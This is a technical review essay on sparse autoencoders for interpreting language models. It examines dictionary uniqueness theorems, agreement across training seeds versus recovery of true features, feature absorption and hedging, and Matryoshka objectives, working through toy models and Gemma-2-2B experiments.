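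4. This is true of every choice of columns in A, and a lemma then shows that the columns themselves match. For k = 2, the plane through a₁ and a₂ meets the plane through a₁ and a₃ only in the line through a₁. The lemma shows that B must have a column along that line.

Song and colleagues tested their argument on synthetic data with m = 8, d = 16 and k = 3. There are 560 ways to choose 3 columns out of 16, so the theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 points. They used 50,000, about one nineteenth of that.

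The count is sufficient but not necessary, so this is less of a problem than it seems. Hillar and Sommer also show that (k + 1) × C(d, k)/β randomly drawn points give a unique answer with probability at least 1 − β. Here that is 2,240/β, so 50,000 points give a probability of at least 95.5%. Hillar and Sommer use uniform random amounts and Song and colleagues use Gaussian ones, but this should make no difference. Garfinkle and Hillar's result requires only 17,936 points if the data use 16 suitably chosen groups of three columns instead of all 560.

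Such a count is not feasible for language models. Song and colleagues measured agreement of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latents and k = 20. That allows about 10⁶⁶ groups of active latents, but they trained it on 500 million tokens. The dictionary might still be unique, but these theorems cannot show that it is.

### Applying the theorem to autoencoders

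Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK autoencoder pushes it toward the theorem's conditions. TopK keeps exactly k latents, and training reduces the reconstruction error. The spark condition follows if the encoder E recovers every k-sparse code f from its reconstruction Af, so that E(Af) = f. Two different codes then can't produce the same point, because the encoder returns only one code for each point.

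But an ordinary encoder cannot do this exactly when the latents outnumber the dimensions and k is at least 2. Before TopK selection, each activation is a linear function of the input. Suppose latents i and j are active with values s and t. Latent j must return t whatever the value of s, so its encoder row must be perpendicular to column i of A. The row must also be perpendicular to the column of every other latent that can be active alongside j. In matrix form, the encoder W must satisfy WA = I, where I is the d × d identity matrix. Since WA has rank at most m, this requires d ≤ m. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, a TopK autoencoder will therefore make some reconstruction errors even if its decoder contains exactly the true directions.

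The argument therefore needs a version of the theorem that tolerates error, which Garfinkle and Hillar provide. If B reconstructs every point to within a small enough ε, each true column lies within C₁ε of a rescaled column of B, where the constant C₁ depends on A and the data. They also give an example in which the error is too large. The true features are perpendicular unit vectors that occur one at a time, and B replaces the first two with a column of zeros and the average of the two. B still reconstructs every point to within 0.71, but it merges two true features and leaves one column unused.

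Spare latents weaken the guarantee too. With 16 true features and the 16 groups of three mentioned above, a dictionary with one spare latent must contain at least 14 of the true features, and one with two spares must contain at least 12. With eight spares, the theorem guarantees nothing. For any k of 2 or more, the guarantee is gone once the width reaches twice the number of true features, and nobody knows how many true features a language model has.

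### Testing agreement against known features

In the synthetic test, Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions. Each data point combined three randomly chosen directions with Gaussian coefficients. They trained TopK autoencoders with the correct width and k, and standard autoencoders, which use a sparsity penalty, using five seeds for each type. They then repeated the TopK experiment with the wrong width and with eight active features per point instead of three.

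| Autoencoder | True features | Latents | Recovery (GT-MCC) | Agreement (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about the same |
| Standard | 16 | 16 | 0.63 | about the same |
| TopK | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| TopK | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When width and sparsity match the true values, agreement between runs rises along with recovery of the true dictionary during training and ends at a similar value. This is good evidence that a TopK autoencoder can find the true dictionary when the theorem's assumptions hold. Standard autoencoders seem to have recovered almost nothing, which is consistent with their low agreement. Their score looks better than it is because random directions in only 8 dimensions are often fairly close to each other. By a rough calculation, two unrelated random dictionaries with 16 columns each would score about 0.6.

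The wrong widths lowered agreement more than they lowered recovery, so in these experiments, no runs agreed closely on a wrong dictionary. But the last row is weak evidence either way, because the observed scores are not far above those of random dictionaries. The related experiments in the appendix use 20-dimensional data, where a random dictionary with 80 columns would score about 0.67 against 800 true features and about 0.5 against another random dictionary.

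In one appendix experiment, Song and colleagues kept the 800 features but divided them into 1, 10, 50 or 100 clusters. As the number of clusters grew, agreement rose steadily from 0.621 to 0.665, while recovery stayed at about 0.74. If each point draws its eight features from a single cluster, as in their other clustered data, then with 100 clusters all eight features of a cluster are always active together. Because their amounts are Gaussian, the data reveal the cluster's eight-dimensional subspace but not the individual directions in it. Agreement was therefore highest where the data contained the least information about individual features. The increase is small, though, and agreement was low throughout.

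Different runs can also miss the same features. When Song and colleagues made some clusters much more common than others, the common ones received a disproportionate number of latents. With ten clusters of 80 features and 80 latents, their fitted formula assigns about 38 latents to the most common cluster and one or two to the rarest. Other seeds should favor the same clusters, since the imbalance comes from the frequencies in the data. All runs would then miss most of the rare features, and PW-MCC would not reveal this because it compares only the latents that the runs learned.

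The experiment in which Song and colleagues varied k could best have tested for stable error. They generated points with eight active features out of 40 and trained autoencoders with k from 2 to 16. Recovery peaked at the correct value, k = 8, fell steeply below it and declined slowly above it. They plotted only recovery, so the experiment doesn't show whether agreement stayed high as recovery fell. They claim in the main text that agreement falls at both extremes, but warn in the appendix that high agreement with poor reconstruction may mean that k is too small and the runs have consistently learned an incomplete set of features.

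The theorem does not cover this experiment either. The data have 8 dimensions, so the spark is at most 9, but the theorem requires a spark above 16 when eight features are active. Any eight linearly independent latents can reconstruct every point exactly in the right amounts. So the uniqueness of exact reconstructions cannot explain the peak at the true k.

### From agreement to truth

If the theorem's conditions hold, one run that reconstructs the data exactly from at most k latents has found the true dictionary, so a second run adds no evidence. Researchers look at agreement between runs when they cannot confirm those conditions, and then they cannot use the theorem to infer that the dictionary the runs agree on is the true one.

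Song and colleagues observe that their result guarantees consistency even when nothing is known about the ground truth. They see this as an advantage for practitioners who cannot make assumptions about how the data arose. It also means that the runs agree on the unique k-sparse description of the data for the chosen k and width, which may not contain the true features.

The coloured shapes from the Apollo Research example illustrate this. Let blue, red, square and circle be four perpendicular unit vectors, and let every activation be the sum of one colour and one shape. If we train four latents with k = 1, the only exact solution has one latent for each of the four combinations, because the data lie along four different directions and each requires its own latent. Every successful restart finds these four latents, so PW-MCC is 1.00. But none of them is a true feature, and GT-MCC is only 0.71.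 Reconstruction error is zero, so it does not expose the mistake either.

With more realistic data, the best approximation can be wrong in the same way. Suppose the amounts of colour and shape vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Four latents with k = 1 can no longer reconstruct the data exactly. The four combinations leave an average squared error of 0.083, and the four true features leave 0.167, so the combinations still score better on an objective based on reconstruction.

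If k is set to 2 instead, then by Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem the true dictionary is the only exact one with four columns, and 28 suitable data points are enough to guarantee this. Agreement across restarts is therefore evidence of the truth at k = 2 but not at k = 1, and the researcher could not learn from any number of restarts at k = 1 that the setting should be changed.

### Perfect reconstruction without the true features

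*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) also models activations as sparse sums of true features, but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The paper assumes that features are so rare that two seldom occur together. The reconstruction loss is then roughly a sum of the errors for each feature when it occurs alone, weighted by how often and how strongly it occurs. This sum is zero if and only if the autoencoder reconstructs every feature perfectly in isolation. With more latents than features, many autoencoders can do that, and some of their dictionaries contain none of the true directions. In the paper's trained example with four features, the loss is close to zero although the learned directions are rotated away from the true ones.

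Suppose the two features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the dictionary has four latents along u, −u, v and −v, where u = (0.71, 0.71) and v = (0.71, −0.71). A ReLU sets negative activations to zero, which leaves two active latents for each feature. Those two reconstruct the feature exactly, yet every latent is at least 45 degrees from both features. Rotating u and v together by any angle gives another perfect solution. The reconstruction loss doesn't favour any of these angles, so restarts should disagree.

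This result does not contradict the uniqueness theorem, because the loss in this analysis measures only reconstruction error. The rotated latents need two activations per feature and the true ones need one, so k = 1 would exclude the rotation. An ordinary L1 penalty, which is proportional to total activation, would also favor the true directions, because it would be 1 for them and 1.41 for the rotated ones. But TopK with k = 2 or more allows the rotation whenever features occur one at a time.

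Training can also get stuck at a dictionary that doesn't reconstruct the data well. Another example by Tang and colleagues again has two perpendicular features with equal weights, and two latents, of which at most one can be active. The first latent has the encoder row (1, 1) and the decoder column (½, ½), and it responds to both features. The second never activates. The loss is 1, whereas the correct solution has a loss of 0. Adjusting only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss, and neither does adjusting only the encoder, as long as the first latent still responds to both features. Tang and colleagues call this a spurious partial minimum. Its decoder is the same merged dictionary that Garfinkle and Hillar used to show the effect of too much error.

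Whether restarts would share this error depends on the weights. If the two features have equal weights, the merged latent can lie at any angle between them with the same loss of 1, so stuck runs would settle at different angles and disagree. If the first feature has twice the weight of the second, the best decoder column for an encoder row of (1, 1) is (⅔, ⅓), with a loss of 1.33. Changing the encoder row to (1.2, 0.6) then lowers the loss to 1.2. Alternating these decoder and encoder updates turns the latent toward the first feature. Every run that gets stuck this way learns the stronger feature and misses the weaker one, so the runs agree on an incomplete dictionary. k-means with two groups and three centres behaved similarly when the groups became unequal.

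The unequal case also conflicts with a general theorem in the paper. Tang and colleagues claim that a partial minimum exists for every grouping of the features that an encoder can produce, if each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. With unequal weights, the two-feature grouping has no such minimum, because either the encoder or the decoder can always be improved. The error appears to be in the proof's gradient for the encoder, where a feature's activation replaces its direction. Merged features may still trap training in practice, but this theorem doesn't establish that the traps are as common as the paper claims.

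### A benchmark with known features

To measure recovery directly, Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench, a synthetic dataset with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is active on 1% of the points, independently of the others. The team trained autoencoders with 16,000 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some encoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.95 with it.

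| Autoencoder | Features recovered | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0% | 0.205 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 0.982 |

JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold that its activation must exceed, BatchTopK fixes the number of active latents per batch instead of per input, and Matryoshka autoencoders train nested dictionaries of several sizes together. The best match among 16,000 random directions would average about 0.15, so the first two methods did little better than chance. The difference between TopK and L1 autoencoders agrees with the small test by Song and colleagues. With k = 32, TopK recovered every feature.

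That last result does support sparse autoencoders, but the score leaves out most of the dictionary. It is based only on the best latent for each of 1,000 true features, so as many as 15,000 latents could correspond to nothing without lowering it. A measure of agreement between runs would include those latents. Tang and colleagues did not measure agreement, so the benchmark cannot show whether agreement tracks recovery.

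The benchmark does not test the theory closely either. With n features, the theory requires each to be active with probability at most 1/n, or 0.1% for 1,000 features. In the benchmark the probability is 1%, so about ten features are active at once. Some of the smaller comparisons also need care. For feature anchoring, a method that ties some latents to known directions, one table reports 100% recovery together with an average best match of 0.436, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

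The benchmark's features are independent, so errors that come from relations between concepts cannot arise in it. Tang and colleagues treat one such relation separately in their theorem on feature absorption. Suppose a latent responds to four breeds of dog. They shrink its encoder row until the breed with the weakest response falls below the activation threshold, then add a latent for that breed alone. This proves that an encoder can produce the absorbed pattern. If several runs learned the same dog latent, the weakest breed would be the same in each, so all of them could lose that breed. But the theorem does not show that training reaches this pattern or that the pattern scores better on the objective, so we cannot predict from the theorem alone whether runs will agree.

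## Feature absorption, an error that the objective rewards

Tang and colleagues left open whether an absorbed dictionary scores better than a correct one. *A is for Absorption* shows that it can when the objective penalises activity. It also contains the most direct evidence that absorption happens in autoencoders trained on language models.

Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature (the child) occurs only when another (the parent) does. The word "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" is a child of a feature for "starts with S". A correct dictionary has one latent for each feature and activates both on "short". An absorbed dictionary adds the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and switches the "starts with S" latent off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active latent instead of two.

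### A toy model with one parent and one child

The researchers built synthetic data from four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature, which later becomes the parent, occurred in 25% of the inputs, and the other three occurred in 5% each. Every input was the sum of the features that occurred in it, all with strength 1. The researchers trained an autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these inputs.

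With independent features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. Then the researchers changed a single detail. One of the rarer features could now occur only together with the parent, though still in 5% of inputs. The two features outside the hierarchy came out as before, but the parent and child did not:

| | Correct dictionary | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent is active when | the parent occurs | the parent occurs without the child |
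| Parent latent's direction | parent | parent |
| Child latent is active when | the child occurs | the child occurs |
| Child latent's direction | child | parent + child |

Absorption was weaker on less regular data, but it still occurred. In one test, the parent's strength varied between inputs. With the child present, the parent latent's activation was 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and 0 when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. In another test, 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, and the parent latent's activation dropped to 0.67 when the two occurred together. The paper calls this partial absorption. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, also absorbed the parent on a larger toy dataset with 12 features.

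### Why absorption lowers the loss

Let p and c be the directions of the parent and the child, perpendicular and of length 1. The proof follows a family of dictionaries indexed by a number δ, which runs from 0 (correct) to 1 (fully absorbed):

- parent latent: encoder row p − δc, decoder column p
- child latent: encoder row c, decoder column c + δp

The argument then takes four steps:

1. If only the parent occurs, the input is p. The parent latent's activation is 1, the child latent's is 0, and the output is p.
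2. If both occur, the input is p + c. The parent latent's activation is 1 − δ and the child latent's is 1. The output is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c.
3. The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ. Total activation is 1 on the first kind of input and 2 − δ on the second.
4. In the toy data, the parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. The expected L1 cost is 0.20 + 0.05(2 − δ), which falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

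Part of that saving is an artefact. The column c + δp gets longer as δ grows, and a latent with a longer column can contribute the same amount with a smaller activation. Many implementations keep decoder columns at length 1 to stop an autoencoder from evading the L1 penalty in this way. With that rule, the child latent's activation has to be √(1 + δ²) instead of 1, and the expected cost becomes

0.20 + 0.05 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

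| δ | Expected L1 cost | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0 |
| 1 (absorbed) | 0.271 | 0 |

The reduction in the objective is smaller, about 10% instead of 17%. But the objective decreases throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the correct dictionary is not even a local optimum, and a run that started from the true features would move away from them.

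No dictionary with unit-length columns can reconstruct these inputs exactly with a smaller expected sum of activations than the absorbed dictionary. By the triangle inequality, the activations for an input must add up to at least the input's length. The input p has length 1 and p + c has length 1.414, so the expected sum is at least 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.414 = 0.271. A dictionary reaches this bound only if every active latent points exactly along the input. The absorbed dictionary does this, and it is the only one that can, apart from versions of it with duplicate latents.

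The seed does not change each dictionary's loss, so the objective favors the dictionary with a loss of 0.271 over the one with 0.300 in every run. The same thing happens in the 2006 clustering theorem, where a unique best solution makes the runs agree whether or not it is the right one.

TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty to reduce, but absorption still helps them lower reconstruction error. If only one latent may be active, a reconstruction from the correct dictionary omits either the parent or the child whenever both occur, which gives a squared error of 1. The absorbed dictionary reconstructs both exactly. With a larger k, absorption frees a latent that can reconstruct something else.

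### Why agreement scores miss it

Two runs that both learn the absorbed dictionary have a PW-MCC of 1.00. Comparing them with the truth would reveal an error, but a small one. Three of the four decoder directions are exactly right, and the child latent's direction has a cosine of 0.707 with the true child feature. GT-MCC is therefore (1 + 0.71 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.93. Researchers who only count matches above the usual threshold of 0.7 would not notice anything, because 0.707 passes:

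| Runs compared | PW-MCC | Latents matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 1.00 | 100% |
| Two absorbed | 1.00 | 100% |
| One correct, one absorbed | 0.93 | 100% |

The parent latent behaves most misleadingly, yet its decoder direction is perfect. Its only fault is that it is inactive when it should be active, and decoder directions contain no information about that. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) use this fact in *Feature Hedging* to distinguish absorption from hedging. When they add latents to a trained autoencoder, absorption by a new child latent changes the parent's encoder row but not its decoder column, so they attribute changes in the old decoder columns to hedging.

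Encoder directions are more informative. In the proof, a parent latent that skips child c has the encoder row p − c. If a second run skips a different child d, its row is p − d, and the cosine between the two rows is 0.5. Paulo and Belrose's stricter score, which also requires an encoder cosine of at least 0.7, would then reject the match. But if both runs skip the same child, the rows are identical and the score is perfect. Even when compared with the true parent direction, the row p − c has a cosine of 0.707, just above the threshold.

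Behavioural tests have the same limitation. Li suggests that studies matching latents across seeds should report how many pairs pass an output test, as well as how many have a high decoder cosine. Two parent latents that skip different words could fail the output test, but two that both skip "short" would have the same effect on the output and should pass.

Comparing each latent's encoder and decoder directions within a single run can provide a clue to absorption that agreement between runs does not. In the correct toy dictionary, each latent's encoder row and decoder column point the same way. In the absorbed one, the cosine between them is 0.707 for both the parent and child latents. *A is for Absorption* suggests that this asymmetry might help detect absorption, but warns that it can have other causes.

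### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

For real autoencoders, the researchers needed features whose presence they could check without knowing the true dictionary, so they chose the first letters of words. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier based on one direction in the activations. They then searched the Gemma Scope autoencoders for the latent closest to each probe.

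In one autoencoder at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, is 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", a word that the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word ("short", "SHORT"), activates instead.

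A latent may fail to activate because the autoencoder has lost the information, so the researchers tested whether other latents still carried it. They set each latent's activation to zero and measured the drop in the model's score for S relative to its average score for the other letters. On "short", zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After they removed the "starts with S" probe direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was getting the first letter of "short" from the "starts with S" component of latent 1085, the latent for that word.

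That component is small. Latent 1085's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but the latent activates about five times as strongly and so contributes a similar amount along the probe. The small component makes the problem for decoder cosine worse than in the toy model. If the rest of latent 1085's direction were exactly the true feature for "short", perpendicular to the probe, the latent's cosine with that feature would be 0.99, and even a strict threshold would accept it.

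### How common it is

To count such cases, the researchers defined an absorption rate:

1. Find the latents that together represent a first letter. Start with the best single one and add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much the model's answer depends on every active latent.
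4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The first step matters because several latents can share a letter harmlessly. One autoencoder had a latent for words with a lowercase "l" and another for words with an uppercase "L", and together they covered the letter well.

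The rate is probably an underestimate because it excludes cases where two latents absorb a feature together and cases of partial absorption, where the main latent is still weakly active. The measurement also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original word has little effect.

The paper reports absorption in every autoencoder tested, both L1 and TopK. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope, with 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a wide range of L0, and others trained for the purpose on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more frequent in wider autoencoders and at lower L0, which fits the explanation, since a wider dictionary has more latents for specific words and a lower L0 makes each saved activation matter more. Reducing the width or raising L0 did not eliminate it. At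 high L0, the first-letter latents missed fewer words but responded to more wrong ones, and no autoencoder matched the probe.

### Whether the same words disappear under every seed

The survey varied the model, layer, width, sparsity and architecture, but did not report repeated seeds, and the Gemma Scope autoencoders all share the same seed. The results still suggest that absorption does not depend on an unlucky seed, because it appeared in separately trained autoencoders for three language models. They do not show whether the same absorbing pairs recur across seeds, for example whether the latent for "starts with S" fails to fire on "short" in each run.

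Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether the same absorption recurs across seeds. Chanin and colleagues came close when they trained ten seeds at each of several settings on Gemma-2-2B, but they report only the average absorption rate and its spread, not which words were absorbed. Gerasimov and colleagues measure whether single latents reappear, but do not track parents and their children.

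The toy model predicts that absorption will recur across seeds for any child feature that gets its own latent. But a child without a latent can't absorb anything, and which words get latents may well depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents mostly respond to rare triggers based on the surface form of the text. Latents for single uncommon words seem to fit that description, so I expect absorbed words to overlap more across seeds when they are common than when they are rare.

 

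This would not be hard to test. Researchers could apply the existing metric to several seeds and compare the lists of absorbed words, although they would need to allow for overlap by chance. Two runs that each absorb 49% of words would share about 24% of all words if they absorbed them independently, and 49% if they absorbed exactly the same ones.

Some evidence suggests that agreement and absorption can vary separately. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Absorption did not fall systematically with more data, and autoencoders trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference. These runs differ in data rather than only in seed, but the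 rising match rate in them was not a sign of fewer absorbed features.

### Objectives that discourage absorption

If the objective causes absorption, changing the objective should reduce it. Matryoshka autoencoders do this with nested dictionaries. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … and add up the reconstruction errors:

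loss = ‖x − x̂(first m₁ latents)‖² + ‖x − x̂(first m₂ latents)‖² + …

The first m₁ latents must therefore reconstruct the input as well as possible on their own. In the toy model, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent latent. On an input with both features, the squared error is 1 if this latent is active and 2 if it is inactive. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the average reconstruction loss. It reduces total activation by less than 0.1, and the objective multiplies this reduction by λ, which was 0.00003 in the original experiment, so absorption now increases the overall loss.

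Bussmann and colleagues confirmed this on a toy dataset with 20 features arranged in a tree. The standard autoencoder's latents for parent features did not activate when child features were present, while a Matryoshka autoencoder recovered the true features with little overlap. They saw the same contrast in a small language model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on Lily and Sue, which had their own latents. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents kept a general latent alongside the specific ones.

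On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the difference was large:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since the objective now rules out some efficient solutions. Training with five nested dictionaries also took about 50% longer.

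Chanin and colleagues describe a more serious drawback. A Matryoshka autoencoder's inner dictionaries are narrow, and narrow dictionaries are prone to hedging, so the autoencoder exchanges one error for another. Absorption subtracts some of each child's direction from the parent's encoder row, while hedging adds some. Chanin and colleagues therefore weight the inner losses so that the errors roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave a nearly perfect dictionary. A weight of 0 produced absorption, and a very large weight produced hedging.

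They also show that one weight cannot always balance every feature. On Gemma-2-2B, they made each inner level's weight a fixed multiple of the next level's. With a multiple of about 0.75, the autoencoder beat both the standard and the ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder on several benchmarks and still did well on absorption. All restarts use whichever weight the researcher picks, so they share the same balance of errors.

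*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder instead. Its autoencoder uses matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) later tested such autoencoders in *SynthSAEBench*, on synthetic data with hierarchies, correlations and known features. The autoencoders reconstructed the data better, but they did so by exploiting the overlap between feature directions, without learning the true features.

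The absorption figures for language models all concern first letters, which researchers chose because the labels are easy to get. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses synthetic data to check whether benchmark scores track the recovery of true features, but absorption is not among the three metrics it lists as suitable for this check. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is too large to dismiss and agrees with the toy models, but it does not establish that the other latents of a Matryoshka autoencoder are correct.

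### Whether absorption is an error at all

An absorbed dictionary loses no information. It reconstructs the toy data exactly with fewer active latents, and anyone who knows that a word is "short" also knows its first letter. One could read latent 6510 as "starts with S, except for words listed elsewhere" and latent 1085 as "the word 'short', spelling included". *A is for Absorption* suggests allowing absorption and using it to find which features form hierarchies.

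Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider it an open question whether a uniquely correct dictionary exists. They also show how the cheapest description can depend on the price of sparsity. They use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a single parent latent replaces all the child latents. Suppose that k children of one parent are active, and that each is the sum of the parent's direction and a part of its own with length α. With a penalty of λ per active latent, there are two simple options:

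- one latent per child: no reconstruction error, and a penalty of λk
- the parent latent alone: a reconstruction error of α²k, and a penalty of λ

The parent alone gives a lower value of the objective once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For two children with α = 1, the best choice changes at λ = 2. If each dictionary minimizes the objective at some value of λ, the objective gives no grounds for calling either one wrong.

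The grounds for calling absorption an error have to come from the language model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term of the loss is directly connected to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term, which rewards absorption, reflects a preference of the researchers. The ablation of latent 1085 is evidence about the model. When the model named the first letter of "short", it depended on the direction the probe had found for S-words in general, not on the rest of that word's latent. A dictionary that keeps "starts with S" separate describes this computation better. The evidence covers one kind of task, and the model might treat "short" as a single unit in others.

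The objection also doesn't justify how people use the dictionary. Nobody labels latent 6510 "starts with S, except for 'short'", because the examples that activate it most strongly don't include the exceptions. Someone who relies on a latent to detect bias or deception needs to know which cases it misses. Editing latents is also unreliable. When the researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for another letter, some words changed completely and others not at all.

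On hierarchical toy data, the standard objective leads to the absorbed dictionary, and a Matryoshka objective leads to one close to the truth. Even if each objective produced the same dictionary on every restart, the two dictionaries would still differ in when the parent latent is active, so more restarts cannot show which is correct. A researcher has to test how the model uses the parent's direction, as the ablation did.

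## Wrong sparsity or width: mixed features from any starting point

Before training a sparse autoencoder, a researcher chooses its width and, directly or through a penalty, its L0, and every restart uses the same choices. If the width or L0 is too small for the data, the autoencoder can, with any seed, lower its reconstruction error by blending features whose occurrences are correlated. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. Unlike absorption, it can happen without a feature hierarchy or a sparsity penalty.

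### One latent for two features

Their simplest case has a single latent and two perpendicular features of length 1, f₁ and f₂. The second occurs only with the first. Of the inputs, 30% are f₁ alone, 10% are f₁ + f₂, and the rest are zero. The autoencoder is "tied", meaning that its encoder and decoder share one direction l of length 1, so it reconstructs an input x as (l·x)l. The latent has room for only one feature, and the natural choice is f₁.

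Let l point at an angle θ from f₁ toward f₂, so that l = cos θ f₁ + sin θ f₂. The squared error on x is ‖x‖² − (l·x)², which gives

- for f₁ alone: 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ
- for f₁ + f₂: 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ

The average error is therefore

E(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0 the slope of the error is −0.2, so the error falls as soon as the latent turns away from f₁. It stops falling where tan 2θ = 0.2/0.3, at about 16.8 degrees.

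| Latent's direction | Error on f₁ | Error on f₁ + f₂ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (0°) | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Best blend (16.8°) | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |
| Equal blend (45°) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 |

Chanin and colleagues plotted this loss and found a single minimum between f₁ and the equal blend. Adding an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 hardly moved the minimum. When they swapped the two probabilities, so that the features occurred together more often than f₁ occurred alone, the minimum moved most of the way to the equal blend.

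Every run that finds the minimum learns the same blend. The blend has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with f₁, which would pass almost any matching threshold. It is also the first principal component of the data (computed without subtracting the mean), and principal component analysis returns the same component every time, whether or not it is a true feature.

### Which features blend

Most autoencoders also add a constant vector, the decoder bias, to every reconstruction. This bias affects which features blend. Suppose the latent is active exactly when f₁ occurs. The bias that minimizes squared error then contains the average amount of f₂ when f₁ is absent, and the latent's decoder column contains the change in that average when f₁ is present. The column should therefore pick up f₂ only if the two features are correlated.

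Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent autoencoders with a bias on four versions of the data, and the results fit this calculation:

| Relation | f₂ occurs with f₁ | f₂ occurs without f₁ | Calculated f₂ component | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | f₁ only |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | f₁ plus some f₂ |
| Hierarchy | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | f₁ plus about ¼ as much f₂ |
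| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | f₁ minus some f₂ |

In the independent case, the learned bias contained f₂ with a size of 0.2, as calculated. This is a separate small error that restarts would also share.

Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the blending for positively correlated features, because a blended latent also activates when f₂ occurs alone, and the L1 term penalizes that extra activation. The stronger penalty did not help with the hierarchy or the negative correlation. With a second latent and the lower penalty, the autoencoder recovered both features perfectly from the same data for both kinds of correlation, so the correlations caused no harm once the width was right.

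### Hedging in Gemma-2-2B

The right width for a language model's autoencoder is unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured how an autoencoder changes when it gets more latents. They trained autoencoders on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and trained both versions on another 250 million. If an old latent had included part of a feature that had no latent of its own, a new latent should represent that part instead, and the old latent's decoder column should change along the new latent's direction. Their score, the hedging degree, is the average size of this change minus the change along 64 random directions.

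On Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was much higher for autoencoders with widths of 4,096 or less than for wider ones. It kept falling up to the largest width, 65,536, but never reached zero. The decline is better evidence of hedging than the failure to reach zero, because random directions may be too weak a control. Decoder columns probably move mostly in directions along which the activations vary, and new latents lie in those directions too.

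One example looks just like the toy hierarchy. The researchers added one latent to an autoencoder that had 8,192, and the new latent learned to respond to CSS links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in CSS links and other links.

Very low L0 also raised the hedging degree in BatchTopK autoencoders, but much less than a narrow width did. This score could easily miss blending caused by low L0, because adding latents does not let more of them be active at once.

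### Too few active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested the effect of L0 directly, using as many latents as true features. The first toy model has five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so an average of two are active per input (a true L0 of 2). One feature, f₀, is positively correlated with the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. The experiments used BatchTopK autoencoders, whose L0 can be fractional because it is averaged over a batch.

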